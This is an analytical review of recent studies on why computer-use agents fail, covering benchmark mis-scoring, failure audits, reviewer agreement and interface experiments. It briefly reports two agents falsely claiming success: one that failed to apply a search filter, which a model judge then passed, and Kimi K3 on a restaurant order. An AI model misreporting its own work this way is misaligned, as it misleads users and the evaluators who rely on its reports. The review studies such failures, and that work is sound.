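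This would be harder on a graphical interface. AppWorld labels the commands that change data, so the software can pause before running them. Clicks have no such label, and the same mouse movement can open a menu or send a payment. Looking can also change data, since opening an email marks it as read. Each extra look takes time, during which the screen may change again. A harness could pause only before clicks that a model classifies as risky, but it would then depend on that model to identify them correctly.

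If an error gets through anyway, an agent may be able to start again with notes on what went wrong. *MemGUI-Bench* reports that an agent with a long-term memory raised its success rate from 27.3% to 49.2% over several attempts at the same tasks. Some of that gain must come from having more chances, but agents without such a memory recovered from far fewer of their failures. Outside a test, starting again works only if the first attempt did no lasting harm.

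## What reviews of failed runs blame

Because a success rate doesn't show why agents fail, researchers read the trajectories of failed runs and decide what went wrong in each. Most reviews published in 2026 attribute only a small minority of capable models' failures to mistaken clicks. The reviews classify the rest quite differently, partly because they apply different rules to similar behaviour.

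### Was the run really a failure?

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. OSWorld supplied 57 of the runs, and the other 93 came from four tests of browser agents: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench and WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow's office software. Before looking for causes, the researchers checked whether each run had actually failed, and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

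In 16 runs, the agent completed the task, but the benchmark's checker rejected the result. One WebArena agent, for example, correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book but was marked as failing. In another seven runs, the task was impossible as supplied. An OSWorld task involving the battery percentage ran on a virtual machine with no battery, and an AssistantBench search for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Five more runs contained too little evidence to judge.

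The 93 browser runs came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which experts judged 1,302 runs. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one case, the user asked which national park was closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, but the checker accepted only the park's name. Such errors can change rankings. On WebArena, the official rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine percentage points.

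Checkers also pass some runs that failed. Lù and colleagues' experts judged about one in six of the runs that the rules passed to be failures. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so they couldn't detect such errors, and their 15.3% doesn't mean that true success rates are correspondingly higher.

Impossible tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 3 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, they account for 5% of the failures of an agent that scores 40%, but 20% of the failures of one that scores 85%. Anyone studying why the best agents fail therefore has to check the benchmark's verdicts first.

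### What went wrong in 122 runs

That left 122 genuine failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model had each independently labelled all 150 runs using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. Where the two groups also disagreed, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

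| Cause | Runs | Share | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating an action that changes nothing | 36 | 29.5% | Verification and feedback |
| Replanning repeatedly without finding a workable alternative | 20 | 16.4% | Planning and specification |
| Violating the instructions | 18 | 14.8% | Planning and specification |
| Choosing the wrong control or position | 9 | 7.4% | Execution and grounding |
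| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% | Verification and feedback |
| Giving a tool invalid arguments, or needing an action it lacks | 6 | 4.9% | Execution and grounding |
| Planning around a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% | Planning and specification |
| Missing or botching a check | 4 | 3.3% | Verification and feedback |
| Losing earlier information | 2 | 1.6% | Execution and grounding |
| Something else, or unclear | 14 | 11.5% | – |

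In total, verification and feedback account for 39.3% of the failures, planning and specification for 35.2%, and execution and grounding for 13.9%. Execution and grounding is clearly the smallest group, but the other two differ by only five runs, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

Execution's share of the failures depends on how broadly it is defined. If it covers only grounding and tool errors, it accounts for 15 runs, or 12%. A broader definition adds the two runs that lost information, the 48 under verification and feedback, and the 20 with repeated replanning, which Dong and colleagues classify as planning. That brings the total to 85 runs, or 70%.

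### One loop, two diagnoses

In one WorkArena run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Dong and colleagues attribute each failed run to the earliest error that made it unsuccessful, even if a later symptom is more noticeable. They count a loop as a planning failure if the agent couldn't think of another approach, and as a feedback failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had changed nothing. They classify the 27 clicks as a feedback failure.

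A reviewer could diagnose the same clicks as a planning failure or a feedback failure, depending on what the agent wrote before each one. If it wrote, "The list is still empty, but I see no other way to find the record," that would be a planning failure, because it had noticed the problem but had no alternative. If it wrote, "I'll open all the results and pick the record" every time, that would be a feedback failure. The reviewer has to rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not be what produced the clicks.

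This distinction matters a lot because the two kinds of repetition together make up 56 of the 122 failures. If all 56 counted as planning failures, planning would account for 65% of failures and feedback for 10%. If all 56 counted as feedback failures, planning would account for 19% and feedback for 56%. The share for execution and grounding would be 13.9% either way.

The loops are easier to detect than to explain. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. They haven't tested one, and a slow-loading page could set off a false alarm.

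### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers can agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

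Dong and colleagues' two model judges gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the runs. Both labeled most runs genuine failures, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, and kappa was 0.71. For causes, kappa was only 0.41, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The judges differed on the verdict or the cause in 74 of the 150 runs, and only about 11 of those disagreements were about the verdict. The labels are therefore informative overall, but the label on any single run is not very reliable, and small differences between categories mean little.

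Adding human reviewers didn't remove the uncertainty. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, agreement (kappa) was 0.59 between the two human groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. These runs included every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher. The share of verdicts that a reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for the Claude model to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

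Model judges can also accept an agent's false claims. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent kept failing to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated the claim and passed the run. Screenshots help catch such mistakes. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 found 8 successful runs that the checkers had rejected, down from 14, and the Claude model found 6, down from 10.

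Other reviews report very different levels of agreement. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two people examined each of 204 failed OSWorld runs. Before any discussion, they chose the same category, out of five broad ones, 94.6% of the time and blamed the same step 85.8% of the time. But they were checking diagnoses that a model had proposed, which may have made them more likely to agree.

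The runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) were longer, averaging 156 recorded steps, and came from several kinds of agent, including browser agents. When two people reviewed the same run, they blamed the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. In one travel-planning run, an agent mistook nightly hotel prices for the cost of a two-night stay. A later check corrected another part of the budget but not the hotel total. The official label gives the original misreading as the cause, but a reviewer could reasonably blame the check that missed it.

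Even the list of possible causes depends on how someone compiles it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro build its own categories while reading failures from the same pool in four different orders. No detailed category name appeared in more than one list, although some of the ideas overlapped. The only list that covered all 144 failures had reached 40 categories by the end and was still growing.

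### Do newer agents fail for the same reasons?

Dong and colleagues' audit mainly covers models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's best agents may get stuck in loops less often. Its 93 browser runs used GPT-4o from November 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5-VL. The paper doesn't name the three agents used in its OSWorld runs.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied somewhat newer models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attributed 53.9% of failures to "task reasoning and control", 17.6% to misreading the screen and 12.3% to grounding and interaction. The largest category also includes memory loss and failed attempts at self-correction, so it can't be compared directly with the 35% for planning in the older runs. The grounding and interaction share is easier to compare, and it matches the 12% for grounding and tool errors in the older runs, even though the two teams used different categories.

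*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 619 failures on long jobs by six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and attributes 57.3% to planning and perception together. Typical mistakes included choosing records from the wrong year and creating events in the wrong calendar application. Hu and colleagues contrast this with two older training datasets, where execution errors made up 84.3% and 71.2% of the causes. Those errors came from human demonstrations or from researchers who inserted them deliberately, so they may be poor evidence of how agents fail on their own.

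OSWorld-Pro, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, tracks an agent's progress without blaming a single error. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, and each task's later subgoals depend on earlier ones. For every step, a judge records which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. These records show where a run stopped making progress, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* applies its checkpoints only to the final result.

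Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks use different tasks, with OSWorld-Pro's requiring an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 for OSWorld's. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OSWorld had been passing badly executed runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly fewer whole tasks (74.8%). Opus 5 may have tended to get stuck earlier, which would have put more of the later subgoals out of reach.

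The same records help separate weak clicking from other problems. For Opus 5, 89.0% of clicks made progress, compared with 73.9% of drags and other pointer movements. The remaining 11% were not all misses, since an agent can click accurately on the wrong menu. For the open model MiniMax M3, only 39.0% of clicks made progress, and the researchers found that it often missed basic targets such as a window's close button. These figures are less certain than the completion scores because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was nearly as accurate as a second person at recognising completed subgoals, but much less accurate at recognising progress.

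Strong models still take unnecessary steps. In one run, Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. However, it spent an average of only 9.5 steps on impossible subgoals, compared with 32.2 for Opus 4.7 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3. This suggests that long, pointless loops have become less common in at least some of the best models.

### When the setting changes the cause

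*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same 200 tasks in different forms, using imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In the ordinary form, a written request states exactly what the user wants. In another, the agent works while watching first-person video of the kind smart glasses record. It has to work out what the user is referring to, and the request or the scene may change partway through. In a third, the agent gets the whole video before it starts.

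GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, labelled most of the failures, and a person reviewed uncertain cases. The rule was to choose the earliest contributing error that the agent never corrected. The table shows the most common cause of failure for each of five models.

| Model | Written request | Video during the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Wrong item and faulty actions, 2 of 4 each | Wrong idea of what the user wants, 9 of 14 |
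| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Wrong item, 5 of 9 | Wrong idea of what the user wants, 23 of 56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Wrong item, 30 of 30 | Wrong item, 48 of 97 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Wrong item, 37 of 39 | Wrong item, 47 of 93 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Faulty actions, 199 of 199 | Faulty actions, 199 of 199 |

"Wrong item" means the agent chose a product, video or place that conflicted with the request, or rejected a suitable one. "Faulty actions" include invalid commands and failures to make an intended change on the website. Almost all the failures of UI-TARS, a small model trained for interfaces, were faulty actions. Misunderstanding the user became the most common problem for GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek when the request depended on video.

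Across the first four models, wrong-item errors account for 90.2% of the labelled failures with written requests. These errors were unevenly spread, with Kimi and Qwen producing 67 of the 74. Many failures have no label because there was too little evidence. Terra failed 12 tasks with written requests, but only four of those failures were labelled, so its most common cause of failure is unknown.

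EgoUseBench has no category for planning. An agent that puts the wrong tortillas in the cart may have planned sensibly and clicked accurately but misjudged which product matched the request. Classifying that mistake as either "planning" or "execution" would add little to the explanation.

### Does correcting the blamed error save the run?

Reading trajectories can show which mistakes agents make and how often, but only experiments can establish whether a run would have succeeded without the mistake blamed for its failure, or how much a better planner would help. At least one experiment has found execution to be the main limit.

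Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restarted 144 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before the error that people had blamed. The agent completed 13.9% of the tasks when it received only its earlier history, and 31.9% when it also received the human diagnosis and suggested correction. The diagnoses evidently identified something useful. But the agent corrected the blamed error in 75 runs and completed only 46 tasks, so at least 29 runs failed even though it had fixed that error.

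Blaming the earliest error also draws attention away from what the agent could have done to recover. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable. By that definition, the typical error became visible only 17 steps later. In one run, the user asked Kimi K3 for their usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported success at step 43. Step 3 is the root cause under this definition, even though the agent had 40 more steps in which to notice the failure.

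To test recovery separately, Hu and colleagues had agents take over failed runs at various points after the first error, without warning them about the error. In the best case, an agent noticed it only 44.0% of the time. The highest completion rate was 25.5%, counting a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. Many failures that begin with a bad decision are therefore also failures of verification, and a review that assigns each run a single cause will count only one of the two.

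## Experiments that supply the plan or change the interface

Agents usually still fail many tasks when researchers give them a good plan, and GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from detailed directions. Letting an agent use code or better controls often helps more, but it also changes which plans will work. These experiments can rule out some explanations of failure, but they can't show exactly how much failure is due to planning and how much to execution.

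### Why change one part at a time?

Suppose the agent in the address task overwrites the billing address, and a reviewer blames its plan, which never mentioned billing. Researchers could test this by running the task again with a plan that includes checking the billing address before pressing Save. If the agent now reliably succeeds, the new plan made the difference. If it still overwrites the address, a better plan wasn't enough.

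An oracle experiment gives an agent correct plans for many tasks to show how much it could gain from better planning if the rest of the agent stayed the same. If the agent then completes 40% of the tasks, better planning alone probably can't take it much further. To learn how much the plans helped, researchers also need the same agent's success rate with its own plans, since 40% is a large improvement only if that rate was much lower, such as 10%.

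The supplied part can also do more than the researchers intend. In the SeeAct experiment, for example, the people who found each element also cleared up the model's vague descriptions. A human-written plan may similarly contain facts about a website that the agent didn't know. Correct plans also vary in detail. "Click Edit beside the words 'Delivery address'" leaves the agent much less to work out than "Change the delivery address" does. When the plan is more detailed, less of the work counts as execution.

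### Human-written plans for web tasks

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites. The tasks came from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark in which experts marked the points an agent must pass through to reach each goal. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these points into short plans, and the researchers corrected any that were incomplete or too specific. One task was to find deals for the Great Escape, an amusement park. The human plan was to open the park's page and then go to its ticket store.

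The researchers first compared these plans with GPT-5-nano's own. The model wrote its plans in plain English and in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation in which each kind of step has stated preconditions and effects.

| | English plans | PDDL plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human steps that matched one model step | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that the model split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
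| Human steps that the model only partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps that the model omitted | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model steps that matched no human step | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of steps (3.0 in human plans) | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The model rarely left out anything important, but it added a lot. Its English plan for the Great Escape task had five steps, including a report on each deal's discount, eligibility rules and method of redemption. Such additions give an agent more chances to go wrong. Agents took an average of 11.9 actions with the model's English plans and 7.1 with human plans.

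To carry out a plan, the model read a text version of each page and chose actions such as clicking, filling in a form or going to a web address. After the model worked on a step, GPT-5-nano checked whether the step was complete. With human-written plans, the agent completed every step in 38.5% of the plans and completed 36.4% of the tasks. Two other small models completed fewer tasks with the same plans, 29.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

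Human plans worked better than the model's English plans, and the PDDL plans worked almost as well as the human ones. So plan quality mattered, but even with a plan based on experts' work, GPT-5-nano failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks.

About 34% of its actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not work. While following its own PDDL plan for the Great Escape task, it tried and failed three times to select the park from a menu. In another task, it needed to filter for the safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices.

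The harness contributed to some of these problems. When the model had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of valid actions. But a valid action can still be useless, and Aghzal and colleagues found that the model often chose arbitrarily from the list when it was unsure.

If the agent got stuck, the system let it replan once, either continuing from the last successful step or starting again. Replanning substantially increased the share of both steps and tasks that GPT-5-nano completed, but Gemini gained very little. Some of the improvement may simply come from having another attempt.

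The new plans resembled the human ones less. In the PDDL plans, the share of human steps the model omitted rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, perhaps partly because it had been instructed to leave out completed steps. The English plans also gained steps that matched nothing in the human plan. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of a plan's usefulness, especially once the agent has discovered that a menu doesn't respond.

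These results may not apply to stronger agents, because all three models were small and cheap, and none had visual access to the pages. GPT-5-nano also judged the results. When people checked samples of 50, they agreed with 82% of its verdicts on individual steps and 86% on whole tasks, so the success rates could be off by several percentage points.

The human plans were also very brief. "Go to the ticket store" doesn't tell the agent which menu to open, what to do if the link is missing, or how to recognise the right page. Working this out is planning on a smaller scale, but Aghzal and colleagues count all of it as "low-level execution".

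### Supplying the knowledge as well

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, left their models much less to work out. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn of the simplest version, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

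Here *S* is the total after turn *t*, *k* is the word for that turn and *D*[*k*] is the word's number. The total starts at zero. The words specify the model's next step, so they serve as the plan, and the list supplies all the knowledge the model needs. Suppose "apple" is worth 12, "river" −30 and "chair" 45.

| Turn | Word | Correct total | Total after a mistake on turn 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
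| 1 | apple | 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | river | 12 − 30 = −18 | −8 |
| 3 | chair | −18 + 45 = 27 | −8 + 45 = 37 |

In the last column, the model adds correctly on turn 3 but starts from the wrong total. Sinha and colleagues would count turn 3 as correct but the run as a failure.

The tested models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had to answer immediately without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

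Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant chance of error doesn't fully explain why long runs failed more often than short ones. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the length of the record was part of the problem. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and more wrong answers lowered it more.

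Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, handled 100 turns almost perfectly when the record was correct, but they too made more mistakes when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They attribute it to the way language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The training seems to have mattered, because asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Asking them to check their earlier answers didn't solve it either, and used up their context windows faster. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works because the latest total contains everything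 the model needs, which often isn't true of computer tasks.

The experiment shows that a model can fail even when it has the right plan and all the necessary knowledge and doesn't have to click on anything. Its errors are mostly in state tracking and simple arithmetic. This weakness is probably less common in today's agents, which usually reason before they act.

It is also unclear how much self-conditioning affected agents doing realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks and judged that something similar occurred in roughly 20% to 48% of them. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't generate an alternative. To show that its earlier mistakes caused the repetition, researchers would have to edit them out of its history and see whether it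 recovered.

### Fixed plans, clearer instructions and detailed directions

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. So for many tasks, it could find a workable plan and carry it out, but not reliably.

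One possible reason is that the agent chooses a different plan each time. To test this, the researchers had three smaller models write a plan for each task from the instruction and the first screenshot, and follow that plan on every run. They also turned off the random sampling that normally makes a model's output vary. The table gives the average success rate, with the share of tasks completed on all three runs in brackets.

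| Model | Ordinary runs | No random sampling | No random sampling and a fixed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% (22.2%) | 29.3% (16.6%) | 31.3% (21.9%) |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% (12.5%) | 25.9% (18.0%) | 26.2% (18.8%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% (15.2%) | 29.0% (20.5%) | 26.4% (16.9%) |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the fixed plan. It helped Qwen, made almost no difference to OpenCUA and made UI-TARS worse. So changing plans between runs doesn't seem to be the main reason these agents are unreliable. The experiment is weak evidence about the value of good plans, however, because the models wrote the plans themselves before seeing most of the task, and a fixed plan can repeat the same mistake in every run.

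Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote each task to state exactly what the test's checking script required, while trying not to give away how to do the task. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Kimi K2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%.

Explanations during the task also helped. In another experiment, agents that failed could try again up to five times. Without an explanation of what was wrong, GPT-5 reached 64.5% and Kimi reached 62.3%. When a simulated user explained how the agent's result differed from what the task required, GPT-5 reached 73.0% and Kimi reached 72.7%.

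Some failures on OSWorld come from a mismatch between the instruction and the test. If an agent chooses a reasonable file format and the test script checks for another, a reviewer might record a planning error, though a person could easily have made the same choice. Real users also give vague instructions, so asking a question at the right moment may help more than a better plan.

Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers next summarised what had worked and failed in earlier runs and gave the agent a plan based on the summary. After two rounds, GPT-5 had improved from 68.1% to 72.5%, while Claude and Kimi had barely changed. The researchers suspect that Claude did not benefit because it often worked through code, and the model summarising its runs could not easily detect the code's effects.

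Detailed directions made even less difference to GPT-5.4. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expanded the instructions for 176 desktop tasks with details such as which menu to open, which dialog to confirm and how to save. One task was to create three audio tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth in the sound editor Audacity. For this task, they added directions to choose "Mono Track" from a particular menu three times and an explanation of how to rename each track.

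GPT-5.4 completed 59.7% of the tasks without directions and 60.2% with them, a difference of one task. It finished about 21% faster with the directions, which seem to have saved it some searching. Qwen3-VL-32B gained ten points from tutorials in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.4 may have gained less because it already knew most of the procedures, although the tasks and instructions also differed.

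This result also casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that agents often couldn't work out the right procedure. They examined 80 of GPT-5.4's failures and classified 61.3% as "workflow execution" failures, which included doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation and stopping too early. If not knowing the procedure had been the main problem, spelling it out should have rescued far more than one task.

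### Replacing clicks with code

Another way to test execution is to let the agent get the same result without using the screen. Many websites have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use to read or change the site's data. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o access to these commands on WebArena's websites. It completed 14.8% of the tasks by browsing, 29.2% with APIs alone and 38.9% with both.

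One task was to count a user's contributions to a software project. The browsing agent opened the list of contributions and kept scrolling, but the user's entries were much further down. After 15 steps, it ran out of time and answered zero. The API agent wrote three lines of code that downloaded the list and counted the user's entries.

The two agents followed different plans, so we can't conclude that the screen prevented GPT-4o from carrying out a good one. One agent scrolled through the list and counted, which is a poor plan when the list is very long, while the other filtered the whole list, a good plan that required code.

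The APIs also came with documentation, which gave the agent more information about what each site could do. The results depended on which commands were available. The forum in WebArena originally had 18 commands, and the API agent completed 9.4% of the forum tasks. After the researchers wrote 13 more commands, it completed 18.9%. In a sample of 100 tasks from all the sites, half were impossible with APIs alone, and the agent completed 33 of the other 50.

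*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai et al., 2025) tested code and clicking, separately and together, on OSWorld. In its system, a planning model divides the work between a programmer, which writes and runs scripts, and an operator, which uses the mouse and keyboard. The system completed 35.7% of the tasks with only the programmer, 50.7% with only the operator and 60.8% with both. In everyday programs such as the browser and email client, the programmer alone completed 16.2% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% for the operator alone.

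Adding the programmer raised the operator's score by about 10 points. Replacing a weaker planning model, o4-mini, with o3 raised the full system's score by 17 points, from 43.4% to 60.8%. The planning model also reviews each result and decides what to do next and when the task is finished, so the larger gain doesn't prove that planning matters more than execution.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of two interfaces, using 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. One group of agents could use only the screen. The other had to use a library of ready-made commands for each program and could not write scripts to edit the files directly. The goals, starting states and checks were the same for both groups, and three models took part in both.

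| Model | Screen | Ready-made commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

Here, agents using the screen easily outperformed those using the command library, mainly because the library was incomplete. Its commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual requirements that the test checked. GPT-5.5, the best model in the command group, completed 48.2% of the tasks. After the researchers had the library repaired to cover every requirement, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3%.

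That 21-point gain didn't require a better model or better planning. But the repairs used information from the test's own checks, so 69.3% is what a nearly ideal library might allow, and ordinary users shouldn't expect it. Even with the repairs, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than before on spreadsheets and documents, and no better on web tasks.

Each interface also made some tasks much easier. Agents with commands could create a four-page diagram in draw.io by adding each page, shape and connector directly, while agents using the screen ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. For chapter labels in Audacity, agents using the screen succeeded through the program's normal menus, but the commands didn't reliably save the labels.

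The choice of tasks can therefore decide which interface looks better. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen agent, in about half as many steps, on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour the command line. *OpenComputer* (2026) got the opposite result on 343 tasks suited to both interfaces: GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% through the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.2% with commands and scripts. That eight-point difference may have nothing to do with the interface, because GPT-5.4 led by ten points when Zhou and colleagues had both models use the screen.

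Comparisons that keep the model the same are more informative. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a model completed 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks (17 percentage points) when it could use the command line as well as the screen. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, some agents already switched to the command line whenever they could.

### Improving the controls

An interface can also help without replacing clicks. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that offers code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with clicking, and lets the model choose among them. The paper compares it with CUA Driver, an existing interface with the same three options. The new interface can carry out several actions in one call, wait for an expected change between them, and report what changed. It also does not act if the target has disappeared or another element has replaced it.

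With the harness unchanged, all four models scored higher on OSWorld with the new interface. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 2.9 points, GPT-5.4 gained 3.3, Grok 4.7 gained 6.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 12.9, from 54.7% to 67.6%. Because both interfaces allowed clicking and code, these gains probably came from better feedback, safer actions and clearer instructions.

The researchers also removed parts of the interface. Without screenshots or clicking, GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, about the same as its 65.6% with the full interface. It could still press buttons through the accessibility tree, so misplaced clicks can't explain why it failed about a third of the tasks, although some failures may have come from controls missing from the tree.

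Another part was a set of written instructions for using the interface. They reduced the share of GPT-5.4's accessibility and screen commands that the interface rejected for incorrect formatting from 17.4% to 1.4%. But the score rose by only 1.6 points, because the agent could usually correct a rejected command and carry on. A reviewer counting these errors in the trajectories without the instructions could easily have overestimated how many tasks failed because of them.

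When an agent succeeds with a new interface, the model understood the goal well enough to reach it under those conditions, but its original plan may still have been unsound. The new interface may have suggested a better plan, shortened the task, supplied missing information or made mistakes easier to notice.

### Why there is no single share of blame

Suppose researchers could supply a perfect plan, perfect execution or both. The following success rates are invented.

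| | Agent's own execution | Perfect execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own plan | 30% | 60% |
| Perfect plan | 40% | 95% |

If the researchers supply a perfect plan first, success rises by 10 points, from 30% to 40%, and fixing execution then adds 55 points. If they fix execution first, success rises by 30 points, and the perfect plan then adds 35. The gain from the plan therefore depends on whether they have already fixed execution.

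The simplest way to explain these numbers is to imagine 100 tasks. The agent completes 30 by itself. Another 10 need only a better plan, and 30 need only better execution. A further 25 need both, so improving just one doesn't help. The last 5 fail even with both.

The failure in those 25 tasks can't be divided uniquely between planning and execution, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. Averaging the two orders would give planning 22.5 of the 65 points and execution 42.5. That split may be useful for deciding what to work on, but it's only a convention.

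In real systems, the order of the changes sometimes matters very little. In Erdogan and colleagues' results, replacing an untrained planner with one that replanned after every action added 30 points whether or not the executor had been trained. But researchers can only find this out by testing all four combinations, and most studies test fewer. For instance, Song, Dai and colleagues tested the weaker planning model only in a system that could use both code and clicking, so their results don't show how much the stronger planner would help a system that can only click.

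### Is execution the main problem or the smallest?

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck for web agents. But Dong and colleagues audited failed runs and attributed only 13.9% of failures to execution and grounding, the smallest of their three main groups. The two results are compatible, mostly because the two teams use "execution" to mean different things.

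Aghzal and colleagues define execution as carrying out a step the agent already has, such as "filter the results by price". This includes finding the filter, choosing the right setting and getting out of a dead end within that step. Dong and colleagues define execution much more narrowly and class most loops and dead ends as feedback or planning failures. The agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times would count as an execution failure in the first study and a feedback failure in the second.

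The agents differed too. GPT-5-nano worked from text and often opened web addresses that didn't exist. The audit mostly covered larger models, many of which could see the screen, so they may well have made fewer basic errors. The studies also measured different things. The audit looked for the earliest error that made a run fail, while the experiment measured how often a good initial plan was enough for success. An agent that plans badly can also fail when it is given a good plan.

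GPT-5.4 still failed about 40% of its tasks when it had detailed directions, which suggests that the experiment's main finding isn't limited to small models. But it's only fair to call these execution failures if "execution" includes tracking, checking and replanning. A more direct test would be to give the agents in the audit human-written plans and rerun the same tasks. If the agents still got stuck on the same pages, many of the failures that the audit lists under planning would need something other than a better initial plan.

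## Does poor execution count against agentic planning?

Agents given a good plan still fail many tasks, often because they lose track of what has changed, don't check their results or can't find another way forward. Whether these failures show that they lack agentic planning depends on what it means to execute a plan. Missing a button when clicking is poor evidence that an agent lacks it. The evidence is better if the agent also fails to notice the miss, though that may show only that its planning fails in some situations.

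### Does a plan have to succeed?

A strict reader of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* could argue as follows:

1. A system engages in agentic planning only if it makes plans and executes them.
2. A system that usually fails to complete what it planned doesn't execute its plans.
3. On long computer tasks, even the best agents usually get something wrong.
4. On those tasks, therefore, even the best agents don't engage in agentic planning.

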